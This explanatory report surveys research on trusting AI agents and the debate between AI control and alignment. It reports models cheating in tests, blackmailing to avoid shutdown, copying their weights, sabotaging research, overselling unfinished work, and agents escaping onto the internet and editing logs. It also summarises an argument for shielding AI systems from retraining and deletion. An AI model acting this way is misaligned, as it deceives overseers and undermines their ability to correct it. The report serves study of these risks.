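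In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. When told that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time, down from 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated 53% of the time, down from 57%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. The runs without the benchmark statement were also tests, so 34% is not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use.

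An agent's awareness that it might be in a test weakens good behaviour as evidence because it raises *h*. In a pessimistic case, an agent with hidden aims suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, but reveals those aims in half of the remaining cases. It would pass any one test with a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.5 if it never suspected tests. Starting from a 1% chance of hidden aims, ten passes would lower that chance to 0.001% for an agent that never suspects tests, but only to 0.82% for the suspicious one. The suspicious agent would need about 34 passes to provide as much reassurance as one pass from the unsuspecting agent. If the same clue gives every test away, even those extra passes add nothing.

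According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in follow-up tests because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Either explanation would account for the good scores. In earlier tests, UK AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but the institute advised caution in interpreting the results, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated.

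More realistic tests should help. UK AISI built one that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than in the open-source framework it is based on. The institute also compared the simulation with records of its own staff's real use of Claude Code. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether models can tell tests from real use and their tendency to sabotage safety research, which lets a reader judge how far to discount a good result.

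Overseers don't need to discount bad behaviour in a test in the same way. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

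Overseers do adjust their trust after failures like these. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Trust should be calibrated this way, but the adjustment depended on incidents that someone could see.

### Which failures a record covers

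Of the five kinds of failure in the budget example, honest errors are the most useful for calibrating trust. They recur, and the manager finds out about them from the ledger or an angry team lead, so she can learn that the agent is weaker on contractors than on payroll. Misread instructions are nearly as useful if she hears about them, but if she never finds out that the agent left out unsigned contractors, she will record that budget as a success.

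The record shows corner-cutting only if the overseer checks the agent's claims against another source, such as the mailbox. Otherwise, the agents that report most dishonestly will have the best records. Manipulation by third parties is even harder to judge from the record, because the failure rate depends on what suppliers do as well as on the agent. The overseer can't tell from a year of honest price lists how the agent will handle its first misleading one.

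The manager could learn the most by keeping a separate count for each kind of task and restarting the counts when the company changes the model. She would then have good reason to check payroll lines less often, but not to let the agent edit the ledger.

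## Does treating an AI as a suspect change how it behaves?

Suspicion changes an agent's behaviour only through something the agent perceives, such as its instructions, a user's messages or the text in its training data. If a manager checks an agent's budget against the ledger after the agent has finished, and never mentions the check, her suspicion can't affect what the agent did. Some people worry that suspicion an agent can perceive helps to turn it into the adversary its overseers fear.

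Treating an AI as a suspect could change its behavior in three ways. A model trained on text about hostile AI might learn that AI systems behave that way. Developers or users might treat it as an opponent, and it might act like one. Or, if a model has aims of its own, signs of distrust might lead it to start hiding them. The evidence is strongest for training data, but even there, stories about AI behaving well have had much larger effects than stories about AI behaving badly.

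### Hostile machines in the training data

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text (pretraining), including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant (post-training). Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model picks up expectations about AI from the pretraining text and behaves accordingly.

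In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For two versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

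| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the others. With two options, guessing would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral as well as hostile discussion, so this result doesn't show that the hostile text caused the bad behavior.

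After post-training, the model that had read about well-behaved AI still did best. It made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the hostile documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training. They trained each version only once, and multiple-choice answers from a small model are weak evidence about what an agent would do with real files.

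Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. If this works in larger models too, safety researchers have little reason to avoid writing about deception, provided the AI in the text chooses well. Tice and colleagues still see a case for filtering some material out of training data, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model work out when its reasoning is being read. An overseer's private precautions could also end up in future models' training data if her company published them.

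Anthropic has found something similar in much larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. Their safety training had consisted mostly of chat. The researchers concluded that in an unfamiliar situation, with tools and a dramatic plot, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

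The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the original expectations probably came from science fiction. That is plausible, but their finding that good stories help doesn't establish that bad stories caused the problem.

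### Insults, warnings and accusations

Few experiments have tested how a finished model responds to unfriendly treatment. *Story Imprinting* (2026) includes one as a baseline for a study of training. A simulated user asked GPT-4.1 for everyday advice on subjects such as medicine and home safety. In half of the conversations, the user insulted the model midway. The model gave harmful advice in 0.3% of the conversations with insults and in none of the polite ones.

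The researchers then trained the model on 6,000 very short stories, all about humans. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by slipping harmful suggestions into friendly advice. GPT-4.1 did not normally retaliate, but after this training it sabotaged its advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. In other experiments, the model adopted more from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones, so a story about a kind colleague who retaliates might do more harm than one about a villain.

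Another model, Kimi-K2.6, gave some harmful advice after insults even without the sabotage stories. In a sample of transcripts, the researchers found that it abandoned safe advice it had already given, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of that advice. They regard this as sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), and it may be the more practical danger for an overseer. A manager who angrily accuses her agent of getting the contractor line wrong may get a worse figure than the original.

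Telling a model it is being watched is closer to treating it as a suspect than insulting it is. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with planted hints towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a user who is usually right prefers B. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. When the instructions added that researchers were monitoring and logging the reasoning, the rate was 21.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The rate rose for some models, such as Claude Opus 4 (from 7% to 15%), and fell for others, such as GPT-5.2 (from 2% to 0.5%). Stronger warnings added at most 6.3 percentage points.

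The warning made the models neither much more open nor much more secretive, which counts against two popular ideas. Mehta got a far bigger response by telling the models to look for hints and report them. They then appeared to report every hint, but also to report hints in 68% of the questions that had none. Some of those false alarms may come from the scoring software, which counted words such as "hint" and "notice" and so could have treated "I noticed no hints" as a report.

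In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less often after reading that it was in a benchmark. If anything, this suggests that suspicion improved the model's behavior rather than worsened it, though the improvement may last only while the model believes someone is watching.

There is better evidence that developers can do harm by how they characterise a model's behaviour during training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study (MacDiarmid et al.) of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Learning to do this made the model misbehave in other ways too. Standard safety training fixed its behaviour in chat but not when it worked as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the association between reward hacking and being bad.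 A model may therefore learn from its training what sort of character would act as it does, so calling it a cheat could make its behaviour worse.

None of these experiments measured how well an agent works after being told that its own overseer suspects it of sabotage. The results on training data don't predict the effect of a manager's wary instructions, because writing instructions doesn't retrain the model. The results on insults and monitoring suggest that such instructions would have little effect, at least on the models tested.

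### The argument against coercion

The philosopher Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks the more serious danger comes from models that respond strategically. Her argument against controlling AI by force runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't build safety rules into a model the way an engineer builds a brake into a lift. The model has to interpret the rules, so developers rely on the threat of changing or deleting it.
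2. A model with goals for the future has a reason to preserve itself, because retraining could overwrite those goals.
3. If its goals differ from its developers', it therefore does better by hiding them.
4. Developers can't reliably detect this, and they can't keep the upper hand forever over systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are.

She concludes that control leads to deception and eventually to an AI takeover. She proposes replacing control with a social contract under which AI systems would accept legal duties and, in return, own their weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computers they need. The contract would also make it a crime to delete an AI system.

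The step from training to threats is questionable. A threat gives someone a reason to act against their aims, whereas training can change the aims themselves. When it does, there is no unwilling party left to coerce. Sekatskaya replies that a model that seems to have changed may be faking. That is possible, but if good behaviour never counts as evidence that training worked, no behavioural experiment could show that she is wrong.

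Sekatskaya's evidence for self-preservation comes mainly from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus by Greenblatt and colleagues. In reasoning that it did not expect its developers to use against it, the model wrote that expressing its honest view on animal welfare might lead Anthropic to alter its values. In one setting, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of runs, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. This is a real example of the behaviour she describes. But the model is old and the experiment was designed to bring out such behaviour, and she quickly generalises from it to language models.

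More recent agents do hide things, though not necessarily to protect themselves. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents trying to maximise their benchmark score coordinated an attack, broke out onto the internet, falsified transcripts and edited their logs. One agent received a message telling it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". These agents seem to have cared more about the score than about their own survival. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in newer simulations models still altered records and hid code changes. Current models can evidently deceive their overseers, but there is much less evidence that they do so because their overseers coerce them.

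Sekatskaya's argument about incentives is stronger. Suppose a model has a bad aim and acts to preserve it. Let *a* be the chance that developers retrain the model if it admits the aim, and *d* the chance that they catch and retrain it if it hides the aim. If retraining is equally bad for the model in both cases, it does better by hiding the aim whenever *d* < *a*, for example when *a* is 90% and *d* is 30%.

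This comparison doesn't depend on the overseer's manner. A kind developer who retrains misaligned models creates the same incentive as a hostile one. A higher chance of detection would help, as would milder consequences for a model that admits its aim. If admitting the aim brought the model only a quarter of the loss from getting caught, its expected loss from honesty would be 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, against 0.30 for hiding, so honesty would be the better choice. Private checks and lenient treatment can therefore support each other, whereas Sekatskaya presents control and cooperation as rivals. But leniency would work only if the model believed the promise of it, and developers could hardly promise to leave a dangerous aim in place.

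Sekatskaya's contract removes a model's incentive to hide by taking away the developers' power to retrain it. That would protect a model with terrible aims as securely as one with good ones. She accepts that the contract can't guarantee peace, but hopes that many AI systems with a stake in it would restrain any that broke it.

### The hidden costs of control

The best-known evidence that distrust backfires comes from research on people. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Falk and Kosfeld had students play employer and worker. The employer first chose whether to set a minimum contribution, and the worker then decided how much to give up for the employer's benefit. On average, workers gave less when the employer set a low minimum than when the employer set none. Many took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave little more than they had to. A higher minimum forced selfish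 workers to give more, which roughly made up for the reduced giving by others.

An AI agent differs from these workers in several ways. The students kept whatever they didn't give, while an agent gains nothing from sloppy work. People already resent distrust, but a model's reaction to it depends on training, as GPT-4.1's behavior before and after the 100 stories shows. Many agents also start each task with no memory of how they were treated before. And Falk and Kosfeld's workers knew about the minimum before they chose. The comparison fits the humans around the agent better. Team leads who learn that an auditor is searching their emails for signs of manipulation might well say less about their hiring plans.

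### Could kindness make an AI harder to control?

Suleyman worries about the opposite mistake. He objects to Anthropic's constitution because it says the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. Anthropic trains Claude on this document, Claude expresses the same uncertainty, and people then treat that as a hint of inner life, which Suleyman calls circular. He adds that a system trained to believe it may have rights would act as if it were entitled to them, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". He published the argument in September 2026 and returned to the subject in a podcast interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered in December. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he would oppose similar measures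 at Microsoft for as long as he is there.

Suleyman is also convinced that AI systems aren't conscious, but his argument about control doesn't depend on that. A system with no experiences could still resist a shutdown if training had led it to act as if it minded being shut down.

*Consciousness Cluster* tested part of this mechanism by training GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and have feelings while still describing itself as an AI. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said it wanted more autonomy, none of which appeared in the examples. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses limiting the surveillance. Two other models shifted in the same directions, but less.

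This supports Suleyman's prediction about what such a model would say, but it is much weaker support for his prediction about control. The model acted on its new preferences openly and only when asked for its input, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with them. The researchers saw no sabotage. The model also didn't clearly object to red teaming, one of the most direct forms of suspicion a model meets. But most of the tests measured what the model said, and a more capable agent with the same preferences might act on them more.

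The constitution that Suleyman criticises also tells Claude to give very high priority to human oversight at this stage of AI development. Claude may disagree and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist correction. Anthropic gives this priority to oversight because training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without knowing it, and people must be able to correct them. Anthropic says it explains its reasoning, and promises to ask for Claude's views and give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, because it hopes Claude will share these values rather than merely obey them.

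Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that giving a model reasons helps. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered its misalignment rate in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This is a good argument for giving reasons, but it is little evidence about welfare. Anthropic's training on constitutional documents and stories reduced blackmail, which counts against the view that the constitution as a whole makes Claude more rebellious. The passages on moral status could still have done some harm that the rest outweighed.

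Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the constitution, one with those passages and one without, and then giving both a chance to escape monitoring that they dislike. Until someone does this, neither Suleyman nor Anthropic can cite a direct test of the disputed sentences. The budget manager's problem is easier, because she can ask the agent for its sources in a neutral tone and have somebody check the ledger whatever it answers.

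## What divides researchers who stress control from those who stress alignment?

Researchers who stress control and those who stress alignment mostly agree that nobody should simply trust a powerful AI system, but they disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. Control research mainly addresses scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. One prominent critic expects disaster to come instead from an AI that hides nothing but produces mistaken research that people can't tell from good research.

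### What an AI wants and what it can do

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to keep an AI agent safe. Motivation control shapes what the agent wants, for example by training the budget agent to care about accurate figures. Option control shapes what an agent can do, for example by denying the budget agent write access to the ledger. Alignment researchers work mostly on motivation control, and control researchers work mostly on option control.

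Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal. Her choice depends on her chance of success, how much she wants the money, how bad it would be to fail, how much she minds hacking, and how good her life is if she stays honest. A rough way to write this, with *p* as her chance of success, is that she steals if

*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss − reluctance > value of staying honest

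Suppose the gain is 100, the loss 50, her reluctance 20 and the value of staying honest 10. With a 60% chance of success, the left side is 60 − 20 − 20 = 20, which is more than 10, so she steals. If better security cuts her chance to 50%, the left side falls to 5 and she stays honest. Raising her reluctance to 35 instead has the same effect. Neither change has to be extreme, and a company could make half of each.

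Societies take a similar approach to crime, making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith complains that the debate about AI concentrates on the extremes of an agent that people could trust with any amount of power and safeguards so strong that its motives don't matter. But he accepts that the middle ground may disappear with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It might have so many easy routes to power that it could find one its scruples don't rule out, and safety would then depend almost entirely on what it wanted.

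### What each side assumes

Control research sets a standard for safeguards without claiming that any particular model is hostile, though it can sound like an accusation. Redwood Research, which does much of this work, says in *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* that it designs its safeguards to hold even when models are trying to deceive people. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt plans for models that scheme, but he writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that he doesn't think the faults he sees in today's models are intentional sabotage.

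Alignment researchers don't assume that they have succeeded either. In a later essay in his series, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test an agent only where bad behaviour would do limited harm, and must then rely on it where bad behaviour could be catastrophic. Predicting behaviour in untested situations isn't always hopeless. For example, Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one.

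Several things make the leap harder with an AI system. Overseers may be unable to judge whether its behaviour in a test was good, or may recognise bad behaviour without knowing how to train it away. They can't reproduce some situations in a test. The system may be working against the test, and nobody can read its internal workings well enough to check. Carlsmith offers an outline for tackling these problems but isn't sure it counts as a plan.

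He also points out that safe tests run out as agents become more capable, unless option control improves. An agent that is good at hacking, for example, is safe to test only behind security it can't break. Control research therefore gives alignment researchers more situations where they can safely learn what an agent wants.

### The argument for control

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, made the case for it in a comment on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He argued that if the first very useful AI systems are scheming, they might escape from the company that built them or sabotage its research on a large scale. In his view, preventing this is good in a wide range of possible futures, and researchers can make progress on it now. He was not convinced that control should get less than about 20% of all AI safety research effort.

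Shlegeris presents control as one research direction among several, not a complete plan, and its proponents don't expect it to contain an arbitrarily powerful AI. The 20% figure is a judgment rather than a calculation. He says he hasn't justified an estimate in detail, partly because he would have to forecast how developers would react to events such as an escape. He thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who would ignore the possibility that early systems will scheme.

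### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth claims that control research deals only with intentional deception, and only with early systems of roughly human ability. Shlegeris partly disputes both claims. He thinks that control techniques cover some threats other than scheming, and that they would still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems.

The next premise is that later systems pose most of the danger. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that an early system schemes successfully. But he expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves technical problems that he thinks nobody has any idea how to solve.

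Wentworth therefore argues that the main job of early AI is to help solve those problems. Some defenders of control aim only for AI systems that are slightly better than human safety researchers and trustworthy enough to take over from them, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. He replies that adding steps doesn't remove the problem, because each generation of AI would have to solve the alignment of the next.

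His last premise is that the job fails because the early AI produces what he calls slop, research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can check it by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could be fatal. The company believes it has a solution and goes ahead. If this is the most likely route to disaster, control research leaves most of the danger unaddressed.

Researchers could accept a flawed proposal from an AI even if it never deceived them. It might flatter them by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. If they asked it to criticise its own proposal, it might raise objections that sound probing but miss the fatal flaw. Even if someone examined the AI and correctly concluded that it wasn't scheming, they still wouldn't know whether the proposal works.

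One commenter doubted that an AI capable of solving old puzzles in physics or biology would produce slop about alignment. Wentworth replied that the same system could do both, because training rewards success when success is easy to check, but otherwise rewards whatever convinces the graders, whose biases are predictable.

### Where suspicion doesn't help

By this argument, the suspect stance may miss some failures. A suspicious reviewer looks for signs that the AI is hiding something, but in Wentworth's story the AI isn't hiding anything. If a budget manager's honest agent used a bad forecasting method, the manager would find out at the end of the year, when the department ran out of money. The programmers who accepted code with silent defects could have run one more test. Researchers with a flawed plan for aligning a superintelligence might have no comparable check.

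The value of detecting sabotage depends on how many of an AI's bad proposals are sabotage rather than honest mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 100 research proposals, of which 40 are sound, 55 are honest mistakes and five are sabotage. A perfect sabotage detector would remove five, and 55 of the remaining 95, or 58%, would still be wrong. If 55 were sabotage and five were honest mistakes, only five of the remaining 45, or 11%, would be wrong.

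A partner stance wouldn't solve the problem either. Researchers who thought of the AI as a gifted colleague might accept the bad proposals even more readily. They would need to understand the subject better to recognise a wrong answer from an AI they had every reason to trust.

Shlegeris accepts that slop is a problem but thinks it would be much harder to solve if the AI were also scheming. Wentworth replies that early systems probably won't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main obstacle.

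### A sum with invented numbers

Another commenter put numbers on Wentworth's argument and reached the opposite conclusion. Humanity has to survive early AI and then superintelligence, so

chance of success = (1 − first-phase risk) × (1 − second-phase risk)

The commenter sets the first risk at 10% and the second at 99%, and assumes that spending a billion dollars on either phase roughly doubles the odds of surviving it. The last row of the table, which combines the two investments, was added for this report.

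| Extra spending | First-phase risk | Second-phase risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |
| $1 billion on each | 5% | 98% | 1.90% |

Alignment research adds 0.9 percentage points and control research 0.05, an eighteenth as much. The commenter would still fund both, because even the smaller gain is cheap. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, 0.05 percentage points is worth 4 million lives on average, or $250 a life. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks control research is worthless, but a weaker one to Wentworth if capable researchers are the scarce resource, since one person can't spend the same year on both.

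The result depends most on the second-phase risk. If that risk were 20% instead of 99%, halving the first risk would raise the chance of success from 72% to 76%, while doubling the odds of surviving the second phase instead would raise it to 80%. Control would then be worth half as much as alignment, rather than an eighteenth as much. People who are more hopeful about superintelligence should therefore value control more.

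The result also depends on money being about equally effective in both fields. If a billion dollars of alignment research cut the 99% by less than about 0.06 percentage points, control would be the better use of the money. Such a small effect is plausible if Wentworth is right that nobody knows how to solve the problem.

The sum also treats the two phases as independent, although Wentworth argues that what happens in the first determines the second. If the phases are linked, a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the second risk can outweigh halving the first. Suppose that control halves the first risk and, by preventing sabotage of alignment research, also lowers the second from 99% to 98.9%. The chance of success rises to 1.05%, almost three times the gain from halving the first risk alone. But if control makes people overconfident and the second risk rises to 99.1%, the chance of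 success falls to 0.86%, which is lower than it would be without control.

### Could control hide the warning signs?

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), the researcher Jan Kulveit argues that control could make the later danger worse. In his view, society already resists takeover by any single agent, so an AI that escaped its developers' control would usually fail anyway, and its failure would be a public warning. Control would prevent many of these moderate accidents but not the largest ones. Kulveit compares it to a dam that holds back ten-year floods but may burst in a fifty-year flood, after people have built houses beside the river.

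A defender of control replied that people who look for misbehaviour usually find more evidence of it. An AI that secretly sabotaged its developer's research would cause no public accident, so the company would learn of the sabotage only by catching it internally. Escape is the only likely bad strategy that might cause more alarm if it succeeded than if the company stopped it.

Kulveit and the defender then disagreed about who would learn of a caught attempt. Kulveit expects a company to say that its safety systems worked as designed, then carry on. He thinks rules change when the public sees harm, as happened in aviation. The defender does not expect any public accident to come early enough to help.

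An incident in July 2026 gives each side some support. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that society reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that members of Congress demanded urgent action. This illustrates Kulveit's point, because there would have been less to react to if OpenAI had used those methods.

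But a forum post called *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* observes that the public might not have heard about the attack if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Sabotage inside a company would have no outside victim to report it. The post also complains that society is still mostly not waking up to the danger, so it's unclear how much the warning achieved. Kulveit doesn't propose causing accidents deliberately. Requiring companies to publish the attempts their safeguards stop would answer much of the objection, because outsiders could learn from them without anyone being harmed.

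### Faster research and unwilling workers

Others in the discussion of Wentworth's essay worry that companies will use controlled AI to build superintelligence faster. If control makes an untrustworthy system useful for research, that includes dangerous research, and alignment may fall at least as far behind. One critic would feel better about control if its advocates also worked for a pause in superintelligence development.

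Shlegeris answers that the objection applies to anything that gives developers more options. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a related criticism of alignment research, much of which he thinks speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Another reply to the objection is that controlling scheming systems speeds up dangerous research only to the extent that they would otherwise have sabotaged it. If they would mainly have sabotaged safety research, control helps safety more. Commenters disagreed about whether safety research would be the main target. An AI with its own aims may have reason to sabotage capabilities research, since a successor could replace it, but that sabotage would be easier to spot because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

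The same critic sees a possible moral horror in building "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus" to extract work from AI systems that don't want to do it. A defender replies that the techniques are objectionable only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over, and that developers should also try to learn what their systems want and provide it where they can, for instance by preserving a model so that they can compensate it later. But the defender concedes that control weakens the AI's bargaining position. If AI systems have interests that count morally, that concession is serious, because an AI that can't refuse to work depends on the developer's goodwill for any compensation.

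Paying AI systems could also have a practical benefit. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers an AI that largely wants to help but whose easily satisfied drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. Satisfying that drive might remove the AI's reason to cut corners, though it might also make the AI try less hard. The proposal doesn't depend on whether suspicion provokes hostility, since it would apply even to an AI that nobody had offended.

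### Slop, as seen by a control researcher

By April 2026, a control researcher was describing something close to what Wentworth calls slop. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He sees this most on large tasks that are hard to check. Projects often seem to be going well until he discovers that the AI was much less useful than he had thought. He would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, though he notes that the comparison has limits.

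He explains the behaviour differently from Wentworth. He calls it misalignment and thinks it comes mainly from training that rewards apparent success. He suspects that something like habit and motivated reasoning drives it, rather than a hidden plan. But he also thinks the same kind of training could produce scheming. If he is right, slop and scheming are less separate than Wentworth's argument makes them.

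When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, so a trusting manager could have found out by asking. However, AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are now several generations old, on unusually difficult tasks. On the forum LessWrong, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" praised *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* and objected to its mood rather than to any particular claim.

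Greenblatt thought these problems had about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance of virtually disappearing. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. Much alignment research is like that, so his forecast doesn't resolve Wentworth's main worry.

### One attack, two diagnoses

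The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into either side's usual account. The agents were pursuing a good score on a test, which was not an honest mistake but fell short of a long-term plan to seize power. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

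According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people who work on AI safety largely saw the attack as a crisis for alignment, while security specialists saw it as a company's failure to take basic precautions. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had both a motive and an option to break out, and removing either would have stopped them. The attack also counts against Wentworth's claim that control is useful only against scheming, because a barrier works whatever the agent's reason for testing it.

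Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that extra money for control is likely to achieve more than extra money for alignment. They want better methods, tools for applying known methods, and organisational changes to ensure companies use them. They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their argument is about what would have prevented specific recent incidents, so it doesn't contradict Wentworth's, which is about a superintelligence that no security team has yet faced.

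### A third answer, institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) want a broad portfolio of defences, with neither alignment nor control at the centre. They call alignment "only one part" of the portfolio and societal resilience its most neglected component. They take AI's power to transform society seriously, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast that happens. For example, a drug that AI discovers in a day still has to go through clinical trials, and they ask how to improve the trials instead of treating them as either irrelevant or fixed.

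They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is a strong reason to look beyond alignment and control, because a careful company can align and restrict its own model, but that doesn't protect anyone from a careless company's model. Resilience also helps when nobody knows why an agent failed. A department that keeps a reserve can absorb a $40,000 mistake whether the agent slipped, misunderstood or lied.

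This position is weakest, and Wentworth's strongest, if a superintelligence could take power quickly. Institutions would have no time to adapt, and a reserve fund would not help after a loss that nobody can recover from. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though far from obvious, that if capabilities rose extremely fast, the first superintelligent agent would be powerful enough to take over the world. But by then, people could have used somewhat weaker AI systems to strengthen their defences.

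### The disagreements about facts

Behind the arguments over research priorities are several questions about the world.

| Question | An answer that favours control | An answer that favours other work |
|---|---|---|
| Will early powerful systems scheme competently? | Often enough to threaten the research they do | Rarely, or so clumsily that people notice |
| Can experts recognise wrong safety research? | Usually, if nobody is sabotaging it | No, even when the AI is sincere |
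| Will today's safeguards work on stronger systems? | At least on moderately superhuman ones | Not even across fairly small changes in design |
| Will the public learn from attempts that a company stops? | Yes, more than if nobody looked | No, only visible harm brings action |
| How fast will AI overtake institutions? | Slowly enough for controlled AI to help | Slowly enough for resilience, or too fast for either |

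The first question is whether scheming by early systems is likely and hard to fix compared with other problems. Wentworth expects it to be unlikely or easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. About eight months after their exchange, Wentworth wrote that they had "identified a crux" and that neither had argued it properly. A system's clean record can't settle the question, because a careful schemer would also have one.

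On safeguards, Wentworth imagines a future system whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole did nothing wrong. Others in the discussion think developers could avoid this by limiting how many such systems they run and what they ask of them, which depends on companies' restraint as much as on technology.

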